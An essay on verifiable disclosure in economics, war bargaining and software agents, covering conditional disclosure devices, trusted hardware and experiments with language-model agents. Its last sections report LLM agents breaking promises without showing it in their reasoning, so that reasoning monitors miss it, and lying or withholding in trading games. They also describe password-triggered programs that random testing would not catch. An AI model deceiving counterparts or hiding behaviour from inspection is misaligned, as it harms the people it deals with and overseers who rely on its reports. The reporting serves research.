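### Why receivers are not more suspicious

Most of these results fit the explanation that naive receivers treat what they see as if chance had selected it. They know that a silent sender could have any number and that an A usually comes from a red urn, but they don't ask why the sender stayed silent or why she picked that ball. Farina and colleagues show that if a fixed share of receivers reason this way and the rest reason correctly, the resulting pattern of mistakes looks much like the observed one.

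*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a laboratory study in which receivers made the same mistake in a different setting. Senders disclosed more unfavorable information when they had two attributes to disclose instead of one, because they expected a receiver who saw only one attribute to be more suspicious about the other. But receivers did not become more suspicious, because they missed the connection between the two choices. So merely expecting skepticism can also lead senders to disclose bad news, at least until they discover their mistake.

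People may also avoid a skeptical conclusion because they dislike it. Hagenbach and Saucet tested this in an experiment where some messages were about the receiver's own ranking and others were about something neutral. They also varied whether a skeptical receiver should assume a high rank or a low one. A patient whose doctor is vague about a test result may be in a similar position, since assuming the worst is correct but frightening.

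### Salad dressing, health plans and films

Field studies also find a lot of silence, but its cause is harder to identify. In a study of American salad dressings (2000), the economist Alan Mathios found that producers did not volunteer the fat content when it was high. A manufacturer knows the fat content and can print it on the label for almost nothing, so neither missing evidence nor the cost of disclosure is a convincing explanation. One possibility is that shoppers were naive and did not treat a missing figure as bad news. Another is that some shoppers like rich dressings, so shoppers do not all agree that more fat is worse.

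Mandatory labeling is a useful test of whether shoppers treat silence as bad news. If they had already assumed the worst about unlabeled salad dressings, the new labels could only reassure them. When labels became mandatory, the dressings with the most fat lost market share, which suggests that shoppers had thought too well of them. Sales figures cannot show whether those shoppers had reasoned badly about silence or had never thought about fat until they saw the labels.

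Ginger Zhe Jin, one of the economists behind the secret-number experiment, studied American health plans in 2005 and found that poor plans tended not to obtain independent accreditation. The burden of accreditation could well explain this pattern even if customers were fully skeptical, as in the models with a fee. Accreditation requires an outside review, and a plan without it may have expected to fail or decided that the certificate was not worth the trouble. Competition complicates the matter further, because accreditation can be worth more to a plan when it distinguishes the plan from its rivals.

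Film releases are the real-world case closest to the laboratory experiments. A studio can easily show a film to critics before it opens, and everyone knows that the studio has seen it. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) found that studios withhold low-quality films from critics, and that the withheld films earned 10 to 30 percent more at the American box office than comparable films that critics had reviewed. If audiences had been skeptical of withheld films, withholding them would have gained the studios nothing. The evidence is weakened because studios choose which films to withhold. A studio might well skip the screening for a horror film that it expects to draw a loyal crowd regardless of reviews, and the film would then do well because of that crowd.

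None of the three studies could observe customers' beliefs the way Jin and colleagues did in the laboratory. The laboratory studies, however, use students playing for small sums. Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that naive buyers cause part of the silence in real markets, but they don't show how large that part is.

### Whether experience cures it

Receivers in Munich grew more skeptical of silence over the 15 rounds, and when senders could be vague, their guesses fell from 32 to 19 percent of the way up the range. They still overestimated silent and vague senders at the end. In three older experiments, by Forsythe and colleagues (1989), King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003), there was full unraveling after enough repetition. But several receivers bid against each other in those experiments, and Deversi and colleagues caution that something other than better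 reasoning could explain the result.

Many buyers don't get the feedback they would need to learn what silence means. Participants in Munich saw the hidden number seconds after they guessed it, but someone who buys an unlabeled dressing never finds out how much fat was in it, and a patient rarely learns how a different health plan would have treated him. Filmgoers do find out that a film is bad, but they may not know that the studio had kept it from critics, in which case they learn nothing about silence. A column on VoxEU, an economic policy site, recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. A notice such as "this restaurant has chosen not to show its hygiene grade" would at least let customers see that the grade was withheld.

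### Making disclosure compulsory

Grossman's objection to compulsory disclosure assumed skeptical buyers. If some buyers are naive, the case for requiring disclosure is stronger. In the calculation with a quarter of buyers naive, such a law would make the lowest fifth of sellers disclose their quality and end naive buyers' overpayment of 0.40. Skeptical buyers would gain a little too, since they would learn each of those sellers' exact quality.

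Such a law does much less when the sender chooses from a large collection. Participants with 10 or 50 balls already showed as many as they could, so requiring them to show that number would have changed almost nothing. Farina and colleagues find that a duty to disclose would also help little when senders have only one ball, even though some senders hid it. In their simulation of that version, the correlation between receivers' answers and the truth stayed at 0.32 if receivers read each ball as before, and rose to 0.34 if they also learned to read it correctly on average. The duty stops some senders from hiding a D, but it also forces scrupulous senders to show an A drawn from a yellow urn, which they would have kept back because it was misleading.

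A regulator could instead demand more items. When senders chose from 10 balls, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between answers and truth from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15, a change that could be due to chance. Almost any sender can find three good balls among 50. Farina and colleagues conclude that more evidence always helps the receiver, but their 50-ball results don't support this.

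Reducing the sender's choice, for example by telling job applicants which part of their record to describe, can also make messages less informative. When senders could show three balls, their messages were more informative if they picked from 10 balls than if they had only three. A sender who cannot find three good balls among 10 probably has a yellow urn, and the receiver can infer this from her poor selection.

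Compulsory disclosure can also discourage people from finding things out. Deversi and colleagues cite several economists who made this point, among them Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite in 1985. When disclosure was voluntary, the sellers who could each pay 0.1 for a private test of their quality all took it, and buyers learned everything. If the law instead requires a seller to publish any result she has, and buyers trust that the law works, silence means only that she took no test, so buyers pay her the average, 0.5. If she takes the test, she has to publish whatever the result is, and she averages 0.5 minus the fee. No seller therefore takes the test, and buyers learn nothing.

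Deversi and colleagues therefore prefer, in many cases, to leave disclosure voluntary but require any disclosure to be exact. A regulator can see a vague claim, but to punish silence it has to prove that the firm had the information. This compromise doesn't help a naive buyer who meets a silent seller, but a duty to publish can distort behavior unrelated to communication. A 2003 study cited by Farina and colleagues found that after American hospitals had to publish report cards on heart surgery, providers avoided high-risk patients and the sickest patients did worse.

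### Rivals who can expose each other

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and the economist John Roberts showed that a receiver who isn't skeptical at all can still learn what she needs to know from two or more senders who disagree about what she should do.

Suppose a judge has to set damages between 0 and 10. She takes evidence at face value and awards the midpoint of whatever range it leaves open. The true figure is 3, and both parties can prove anything true about it. If neither says anything, she awards 5. The defendant can lower the award to 1.5 by proving that the damages are at most 3. The claimant then proves that they are at least 3, so the judge awards 3 without having to ask why either party said what it did. No other award can last, because the defendant gains by proving the true figure whenever the award is above it, and the claimant gains by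 doing so whenever the award is below it.

This works only if every wrong decision leaves somebody who would prefer the right one and can prove it. Suppose the true figure is 8 and only the defendant has the evidence. He proves the damages are at most 8, and the judge awards 4. The claimant knows this is too little but cannot prove it. Rivalry also doesn't help if the parties want the decision to err in the same direction. Two regional managers who both want too much capacity will not correct each other, and a settlement between the claimant and the defendant could remove the conflict the judge relies on.

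Competition often doesn't lead sellers to disclose their quality when each can prove only her own. Suppose one seller has quality 2, her rival has quality 1, and naive buyers assume that any silent seller has quality 3. If the better seller proves that her quality is 2, she looks worse than her silent rival, so both stay silent, however hard they compete. If each could test the other's product, each would publish the result, and buyers would know both qualities.

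Choice among sellers may even make buyers less careful. Burdea and colleagues describe an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which receivers either dealt with one sender or chose among four after seeing their messages. Receivers were less skeptical when they could choose. Penczynski and Zhang suggest that choosing may have given receivers an illusion of control over the evidence.

A courtroom is closer to what Milgrom and Roberts had in mind, since the parties want opposite verdicts and each can attack the other's case. But there too the parties may hold different evidence. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, models two opponents who gather evidence and choose what to disclose. One party can then question the other to persuade the court that the other has withheld something. Without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse.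 A party who has disclosed everything can still look evasive under questioning, and a court quick to suspect concealment will sometimes rule against her for it.

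## From honest reports to joint action

Hard evidence can make an agent honest with another that wants something different, but it doesn't follow that evidence can also make them act together. That would follow if agents with different goals failed to cooperate only because each hid what it knew. Verification would then let them act together by ending the hiding, whatever each of them wanted.

Verification stops agents from hiding information only under conditions that often fail, such as that evidence is free to provide and the receiver is skeptical. Even if those conditions hold, the argument that honest reports lead to cooperation depends on whether hidden information is what prevents cooperation and whether revealing it is enough.

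### Sales that should have happened

The best evidence that hidden information prevents cooperation concerns a simple joint action, a sale. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows only what the object is worth to them, not what it is worth to the other, and they ought to trade whenever the buyer values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee this if the two ranges of possible values overlap and any value within them may occur. The proof assumes that either party may walk away and that nobody subsidizes the sale.

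Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each party names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which both parties shade their prices. A seller who values the object at 0.45 asks for 0.55, and a buyer who values it at 0.60 bids 0.48. They don't trade, although both would have gained from a price of 0.50. The parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, so 44 percent of the worthwhile sales never happen. These are the sales with the least to gain, and they account for 16 percent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better on average.

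A broker could remove any gain from misreporting by charging the buyer the value the seller reports for the object and paying the seller the value the buyer reports. But the broker would lose the difference on every sale. This loss would average 1/6 for each pair of traders, which is as much as trade is worth to them, and no smaller subsidy would be enough.

Proof would remove the waste without that expense. Suppose the buyer and seller can prove their values and have agreed to trade at the midpoint between them. The seller assumes that a silent buyer values the object at 1, and the buyer assumes that a silent seller values it at 0, so neither can do better than to prove their true value. They also need the agreement on price, because a seller who could set the price after seeing the buyer's proof would take the whole gain from trade, like the monopolist who learns what his customer will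 pay.

Private information does not always cause waste, though. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. If the buyer and seller trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, every worthwhile sale takes place and nobody has to prove anything.

### Why states fight over what they could divide

War is a far more destructive failure to agree. Two states that fight over territory end up with some division of it, and both would have been better off agreeing to that division without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them from doing so.

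In his example, two players can split $100 or fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If their chances are even, each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure of winning, each expects $80, and no split satisfies both. Rational players can disagree like this only if they know different things. They could compare what they know, settle on the true odds and find a split.

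Fearon argues that states have reasons to misrepresent what they know. A state gets better terms if others think it strong or determined, so its statements are cheap talk. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect; three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

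A strong state may also want to hide its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. If Russia had known this too, it might have made the concessions Japan wanted. But Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to win.

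Fearon is cautious about how often ignorance of military strength leads to war. If it often did, we would expect leaders to lower their estimates of their own chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, but he knew of no crisis in which they clearly had. Leaders do often revise their views of an opponent's *willingness* to fight, but a state would find its willingness much harder to prove than its strength, which it could show by letting someone count its guns.

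### When nothing is hidden

Suppose two fishing crews share a lake for one season. If both limit their catch, each earns 3, and if both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Whatever the other does, each crew earns more by overfishing, so both overfish and earn 1. This is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and the crews face it even though each knows everything about the other's payoffs and motives and so has nothing left to disclose.

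Even if one crew commits to a smaller catch by locking away half its nets, the other still prefers 5 to 3. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no one-sided commitment leads to cooperation in this game. A conditional commitment can, such as "we will limit our catch if you are bound by this same promise". Adam Kalai and three colleagues proposed commitments of this kind in 2010.

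The conditional promise also depends on verification, because each crew has to check that the other is bound. But the crews also need a means of binding themselves. Without one, a perfect inspection of the other crew shows only that it is going to overfish.

States can be stuck in the same way. Suppose a territory is worth 1, a war costs each side 0.1, and whichever state attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Each state can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 0.55 to keep the peace. Together they need 1.1, which is more than the territory is worth. If both mobilize at once, each expects 0.4. Both would prefer an even split to that war, but neither can trust the other to respect it.

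A change in relative power can have the same effect. In a two-year version of Fearon's model, the territory is worth 1 a year and the winner of a war keeps it from then on. A rising state would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.8 next year, and war again costs each side 0.1. If the declining state fights now, it expects 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, it can get at most the whole territory this year and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 next year, which is what it could then expect from fighting. The total is only 1.1, so it attacks. Both states would have done better if the declining one had kept 0.7 of the territory in each year, but both know that the rising state will have no reason to honor such a deal next year.

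Fearon thinks this may have contributed to the war between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Finland refused to give up some small islands partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more.

Disputes over indivisible things are similar. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on future AI systems, gives the example of two countries that both want a holy site. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would then have no reason to give it up. Powell (2006) likewise argues that when an indivisible prize leads to war, the real problem is that the parties cannot commit to an agreement.

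### Truth that arrives too early

In these cases, further disclosure would be useless, and it can also be harmful. Suppose one farmer works a hillside and another a valley. In a wet year, the hillside yields 90 sacks of grain and the valley 10, and in a dry year the yields are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree in spring to pool their harvests, each is certain of 50 sacks; otherwise each gets 90 or 10. For a farmer whose satisfaction is the square root of the number of sacks, that gamble is only as good as getting 40 sacks for certain.

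If a forecaster who is never wrong announces the weather before the farmers agree to share, the one who is about to harvest 90 sacks will refuse. If the farmers know the forecast is coming, each faces the gamble worth 40 sacks instead of the certain 50, so each would give as many as 10 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, reached this conclusion for a whole market. He found that traders who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider *not* to reveal the state of the world before they trade. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. He added that the loss must be weighed against any use people can make of the news. The farmers, for example, might plant different crops if they knew the weather. *The Two Faces of Information* describes the same trade-off. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own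 but weakens the markets in which they insure each other.

Neither farmer in this example hides anything. The forecast hurts them because they can rely on it, just as clean genetic tests end the common insurance premium. The forecast would do no harm if it came after they had agreed to pool. In both cases, people need to commit to sharing the risk before they learn the facts.

### A country with a weak point

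The order of promises and disclosures matters in a different way when disclosing proof would expose an agent to attack. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts a model of war by the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether it is weak, with a 0.3 probability of winning, or strong, with a 0.7 probability. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, so a weak country 2 accepts any share of at least 0.2 and a strong one any share of at least 0.6.

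Country 1 can ensure peace by offering 0.6, which leaves it 0.4. If it offers 0.2 instead, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak. When country 2 is strong, the offer leads to war, and country 1 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If q is the probability that country 2 is strong, the low offer brings country 1 an average of

0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q,

which is more than 0.4 whenever q is below 2/3. Suppose q is 0.4. The low offer is then worth 0.56, so country 1 makes it, and there is a war in four cases out of ten.

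A strong country 2 might prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose that if country 1 makes a sneak attack on the weak point, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.15, but if it attacks the other place, it loses 0.2. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, but after an inspection it would know where to attack. It would offer 0.6, the least that a strong country 2 accepts, and also attack the weak point, leaving country 2 with 0.45. Country 2 expects 0.6 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

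Even if country 1 takes this silence to mean that country 2 is weak, a strong country 2 would still rather fight than be inspected.

### Disclosure with a condition attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 and a weak one gets 0.3, each 0.1 more than it expects from war.

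In their general model, each player submits a *device*, a rule that takes the other players' devices as input and determines what the player will do and to whom the player's type will be revealed. To sustain an agreement, all players submit the same device. If everyone has done so, each device reveals its player's type to the others and carries out the agreement. If one player has submitted something else, the other players' devices reveal nothing to that player, but they share their players' types with one another and carry out a joint punishment.

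The devices compare each other directly because conditions such as "I will reveal my type if you reveal yours" could be circular, with each device waiting for the other. They also have to withhold information from a player who deviates. In an earlier proposal by the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, devices disclosed unconditionally, so a deviator could use the information against the players trying to punish it.

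A *folk theorem* describes all the outcomes that players can sustain in equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players with these devices can sustain any outcome that meets two requirements. Some joint plan must be able to produce the outcome, and every type of every player must get at least what it could secure while the others punished it without revealing their own types. The second requirement is needed because otherwise some type could do better by submitting a different device, however the others responded. When it is met, a player who submits a different device is punished and gains nothing.

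This theorem does not require *incentive compatibility*, the condition that no type would gain if the others treated it as a different type. The agreement between the two countries violates that condition, because a weak country 2 would rather get the strong country's 0.7 than its own 0.3. The economist Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can bind themselves but cannot prove their types, and those players can sustain only incentive-compatible outcomes. With conditional disclosure, the weak country would still like to pass for strong, but it cannot, because the offer depends on the type its device reveals, the device can reveal only the true type, and revealing nothing leads to punishment.

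Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result also depends on incentive compatibility, so such devices would avoid it. The buyer and seller could each reveal a value only if the other did so too and was bound to trade at the midpoint between the two values.

The theorem guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that everyone prefers it to what they had before. With q at 0.4, the countries' payoffs are:

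| Arrangement | Country 1, on average | Weak country 2 | Strong country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.60, through war |
| Disclosure in return for a share equal to the chance of winning | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Disclosure in return for 0.08 less than that | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

In the second row, country 1 does slightly worse than it did without disclosure. It accepts this only because country 2's device would otherwise fight whatever its type, leaving country 1 with 0.44 on average. In the third row, everyone gains. Both arrangements are efficient, and the theorem does not select between them.

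### Proving only what matters

Country 2 needs the condition only because the inspection also reveals its army's weak point. Suppose inspectors could certify the army's strength without learning where the weak point is. A strong country 2 could then prove its strength without the condition. Country 1 would offer it 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is more than the 0.2 it expects from war. Country 1 would not attack the weak point because it would still have to guess the location. A country 2 that proved nothing would accept 0.2.

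DiGiovanni and Clifton write that a strong country prefers to disclose when doing so exposes no weakness. In this example, though, it is indifferent, because it expects 0.6 from war and the offer also gives it 0.6. Country 1 makes the only offer, so it keeps everything that peace saves. Peace is therefore an equilibrium, but so is silence followed by war. If country 1 had committed to offering 0.62 in return for proof of strength, the strong country would have a definite reason to disclose, and unraveling would follow.

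A table in their paper compares what different kinds of disclosure make possible for players who can already make binding conditional promises. In plain words, they can reach an efficient agreement that is acceptable to every type in these circumstances:

| | Players can prove everything or nothing | Players can also prove part of what they know |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional disclosure | Always | Always |
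| Unconditional disclosure only | If disclosure unravels completely, or if no type would gain by passing for another | If disclosure unravels far enough that nobody would gain by lying about the rest |

The war example with full inspections belongs in the lower left cell and meets neither condition there. With separate proof of strength, it belongs in the lower right cell and meets the condition there. Country 1's offer then depends only on strength, so country 2 would gain nothing by lying about its weak point.

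Partial proof is not always enough, because the fact that would settle a dispute can also be one that an enemy would exploit. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and the higher the camp, the tougher they are. An enemy that learns how tough they are also learns something about where to land its paratroopers. The village can prove any true statement, but in one equilibrium it reveals the camp only when the warriors are above a certain height. When they are lower, the two sides may fight even though both would have preferred to settle. Conditional disclosure would make a settlement possible here too.

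Firms can approximate conditional disclosure with the help of a court. A company considering a sale shows its books only to bidders who have signed a confidentiality agreement, which a court can enforce. States have no comparable court. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) acknowledge that their devices require more transparency and commitment power than institutions or AI systems had at the time, and they present the result as an ideal to work toward.

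### Facts, bargains and goals

"Acting as one" can mean several things. Agents may *share the facts*, so that each knows what the others know. They may reach an *efficient bargain*, meaning there is no other outcome they would all prefer. Or they may *share a goal*, so that they rank outcomes the same way.

A contest that DiGiovanni and Clifton borrow from earlier work shows how much the first two can differ. Two firms lobby for a contract, and each loses what it spends whether or not it wins. The contract's value to each firm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the firm itself knows it. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and a firm that values the contract at v spends v²/2. A firm with a value of 0.8 therefore spends 0.32, wins eight times out of ten and gains 0.32 on average. With conditional devices, the two firms could reveal their values and agree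 that the one with the higher value will spend almost nothing and the other will spend nothing. The firm with a value of 0.8 would then gain nearly 0.64 on average.

To get this result, the firms need binding promises as well as proof of their values. Without the promises, if the firm with the higher value planned to spend 0.01, the other could spend 0.02 and win.

Even with both, they may fail to agree on terms. Suppose country 2's device admits inspectors only if country 2 gets a share equal to its chance of winning, while country 1's device is bound to offer 0.08 less. Either set of terms would have kept the peace, but the devices don't match, so country 2 reveals nothing, and if it is strong, there is a war. Clifton argues that better proof and more credible promises cannot remove this danger, because agents may have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They could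 reduce it with fallback promises, such as a second bargaining procedure to use if their first demands clash. He also warns that a modest improvement in credibility could make matters worse by encouraging agents to commit to threats.

With some agents, there may be no possible bargain. A spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as gains, so it has less reason to avoid a fight. In the extreme case, there is no outcome that both sides prefer to fighting, and proof of what the agent wants would only confirm this.

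| Tool | Shared facts | Efficient bargain | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof without binding promises | Yes, if disclosure unravels | Only if each party will want to keep the bargain | No |
| Binding promises without proof | Only facts that nobody gains by misstating | Only if it is incentive compatible | No |
| Conditional disclosure with binding promises | Yes | Yes, if the parties settle on the same one | No |
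| A jointly built successor | Its makers must be able to check what it will do | Yes, if they agree on its goal | Yes, but only in the successor |

The last column is mostly "no" because proof and promises change what agents know and do, not what they want. On matters the treaty covers, two countries with an efficient treaty may behave like a single agent with a goal somewhere between theirs. But country 1 pays 0.62 because it has to, and would rather have the whole territory. If someone finds oil in a place the treaty doesn't mention, the two countries will again want different things.

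The successor in the last row comes from Clifton, who suggests that advanced AI systems could perform a "value handshake". Two systems would build a third whose single goal is to follow their treaty, rather than promising to keep the treaty themselves. The makers would still have their own goals. Before handing over any power, each would need to know that the new system had the agreed goal and that the other maker could not change it afterwards.

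## Verifiable disclosure between software agents

The makers of a joint successor would have to look inside it, which people can't do with one another. When a negotiator swears that $600 is her highest price, the other side can judge her honesty only by outward signs. Some writers on AI expect programs' claims to be easier to verify, because others can read, copy and test the programs.

### Reading, copying and testing a program

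Suppose each of the two fishing crews on the lake leaves its decision to a short program that can read the other crew's program before acting. A program could limit the catch if the other's text is identical to its own, and overfish otherwise. If both crews use this program, each earns 3. If only one does, its program overfishes, and the other crew earns at most 1. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this arrangement a *program equilibrium* in 2004. The devices that carry out conditional disclosure compare each other in much the same way.

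Copying helps when an agent has something to hide. Clifton suggests that two agents could copy themselves and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would then send back only the information the agents need to reach a bargain. In the example of the country with a weak point, they would report that its army is strong but not where the weak point is, whereas human inspectors would return knowing both.

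A tester can also put a copy through the same temptation thousands of times without the copy remembering earlier trials. If it keeps its word in 3,000 randomly chosen situations, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that it would break its word in fewer than one in a thousand such situations. But random trials would almost never expose a program that breaks its word only when it receives a particular 20-character password.

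### What an inspection can miss

An inspection is useful only if the inspected program is the one that later acts. An owner could show an honest program and run a different one, or arrange for another to take over later. Showing one program doesn't prove that she has no other. Clifton also doubts that one side could always verify that the other had disclosed its real private information.

Complexity is another obstacle. The fishing program fits on one line, but a language model consists of billions of numbers (weights), none of which is a description of what the model is trying to achieve. Clifton thinks the only way to learn how willing a complex agent is to fight may be to run simulations of what it would do, which take a lot of computing power.

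Researchers can sometimes find parts of a model that influence its choices. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied two small language models playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first. When they removed this pattern, the models switched more often between cooperating and defecting. This shows that the pattern affects play, but not how a model would act if breaking a treaty became very profitable, which anyone relying on the treaty needs to know.

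A thorough inspection can also reveal too much. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer's agent whose user hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The agent needs both figures to bargain well, but a seller who could read its instructions would ask for $1,000. A seller with a full copy of the agent could also practice on it until he found the arguments that worked best.

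A third system with much more computing power could inspect both sides and tell each only what it needed to know. If the two sides built it together, neither could easily bias it in secret. But it would have to stay well ahead of both as they improved, which could take more resources than their agreements saved. Clifton points out that early AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they could build transparent successors. Even a system that could make itself more transparent might delay because a rival could get ahead while it did so.

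### What hardware and proofs can certify

Existing technology deals with part of this. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a computer chip where the machine's owner can't see or alter a running program. The chip can issue an *attestation*, which contains a fingerprint of the program's code, signed with a key the manufacturer built in. Anyone who has the code can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation. If they match and the chip is secure, the chip is running the program that person inspected.

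A cryptographic *proof of computation* does a similar job without special hardware. Whoever runs a program also produces a short proof that the program returned a particular output for a particular input. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation, and some kinds of proof keep the input secret.

Neither a proof nor an attestation shows that the input was true. Suppose a borrower's program reads her bank statement and reports that she has at least $10,000. A proof can show that the program read the file correctly, but she may have written the file herself, so the lender also needs the bank's signature on it. If the program is a language model, an attestation can show which weights ran, but someone still has to find out how a model with those weights will behave.

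*PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, shows that it matters a lot who signs. In a test with 712 false messages, receivers accepted all of them when the messages were plain. When each sender had to sign its own messages, receivers still accepted 643, because a lying sender can sign a lie. The new protocol asks for evidence that the sender could not have produced itself. With it, receivers accepted only 10 of the false messages, all backed by outdated evidence. They rejected 626 and let the other 76 through labeled as unproven. Receivers therefore need to doubt labeled claims, since one that ignored the labels would still have believed those 76 lies.

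Sealed hardware is also a practical way to disclose information conditionally. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), by Matthew Stephenson and four colleagues, applies it to the sale of inventions. Suppose an invention is equally likely to be worth $100,000 or nothing to an investor, and an inventor with a good one could earn $60,000 by developing it alone. An investor who can't examine the invention will pay at most the average, $50,000, so inventors with good ideas refuse to sell and only worthless inventions are left on the market. But if an inventor explains her idea first, the investor can use it without paying her.

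Stephenson and his colleagues have the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, where the agents examine the invention and negotiate. If they agree on a price, such as $80,000, the program releases the contract. Otherwise, it deletes everything they said. Disclosure no longer carries the proprietary cost that made silence reasonable, so the investor's agent can treat a refusal to explain the idea as a bad sign. The agents may still make mistakes, such as paying too much or revealing too little, but *NDAI Agreements* finds that the arrangement can withstand a wide range of such errors, partly because the investor can cap his agent's spending.

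### Whether agents trust the sealed room

An inventor's agent will speak freely in a sealed environment only if it believes it is in one. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models acting as sellers' agents. Each model answered a buyer's question about each of ten inventions five times under each of four conditions, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

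| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure, according to the instructions | 0.45 |
| The same, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| The same, and an attestation check failed | 0.09 |

Simply stating that the environment was secure raised disclosure by almost half, although anyone could have written that statement. A passing check added little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's each fell by about 71 percent. After a failed check, all ten models disclosed less.

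Bottazzi and Park conclude that language models can detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety. This seems a little harsh, because the models received the result of the check as text, and a dishonest operator can make a tool return "true" as easily as he can write a reassuring instruction. In the experiment, the environment really was insecure and the attestation was simulated. The inventor would probably be safer checking the attestation herself before giving her agent the secret.

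Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried sealed negotiations in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and betray alliances. Language models that could negotiate under seal formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that negotiated normally. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models had not understood the protection, so they ran the disclosure test.

### Agents that could say anything

In other experiments, agents sent each other messages that nobody could check. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what nine language models did after making a public promise in six games with three to five players. In one game, each player has 5 tokens and may put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among the players. If all four players put in everything, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one player promises 5 but puts in nothing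 while the others put in everything, that player ends up with about 10.6 and the others with about 5.6 each.

The models broke 56.6 percent of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B, a small open model, to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Models broke their promises 73 percent of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38 percent of the time when their gain would hurt the group.

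These figures overstate how dishonest the models were. Shi and colleagues assigned the promises and told each model what it had announced, so no model broke a promise it had chosen to make. Some of the broken promises also benefited everyone. Suppose four fishermen have announced catches of 4, 3, 3 and 3, and the lake collapses if they take more than 12 in total. The first fisherman saves everyone's catch by taking 3 instead of 4, but this still counts as a broken promise.

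When the models broke a promise, most of them usually showed little or no awareness of it in their written reasoning. A monitor that searched that reasoning for an intention to deceive would have missed most cases.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave agents a reason to hide facts from one another. Three agents traded shares in the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million. Each knew part of the answer, and together they knew all of it. In some markets they could also post public comments, which could be true or false. If every trader had posted what it knew, and the others had believed it, the price would have immediately reflected the right answer.

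Across the first 1,772 markets, with eight models, comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the experiment was large enough to reveal even a fairly small one. A second wave brought the total to 3,500 markets and didn't change this result. Agents wrote an average of 84 words in their private notes and 40 in their public comments. Another model judged whether each comment revealed what the trader knew, withheld it or stated the opposite. Withholding and lying were more common in the harder markets.

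A trader can lose by revealing its information if it will trade again, but not if it is making its last trade. The agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market might end, even when they knew that the market would run for nine rounds. Traders whose own last move came in another round revealed hardly more than usual in that round. The agents seem to have been reacting to familiar numbers instead of working out when revealing information could no longer hurt them.

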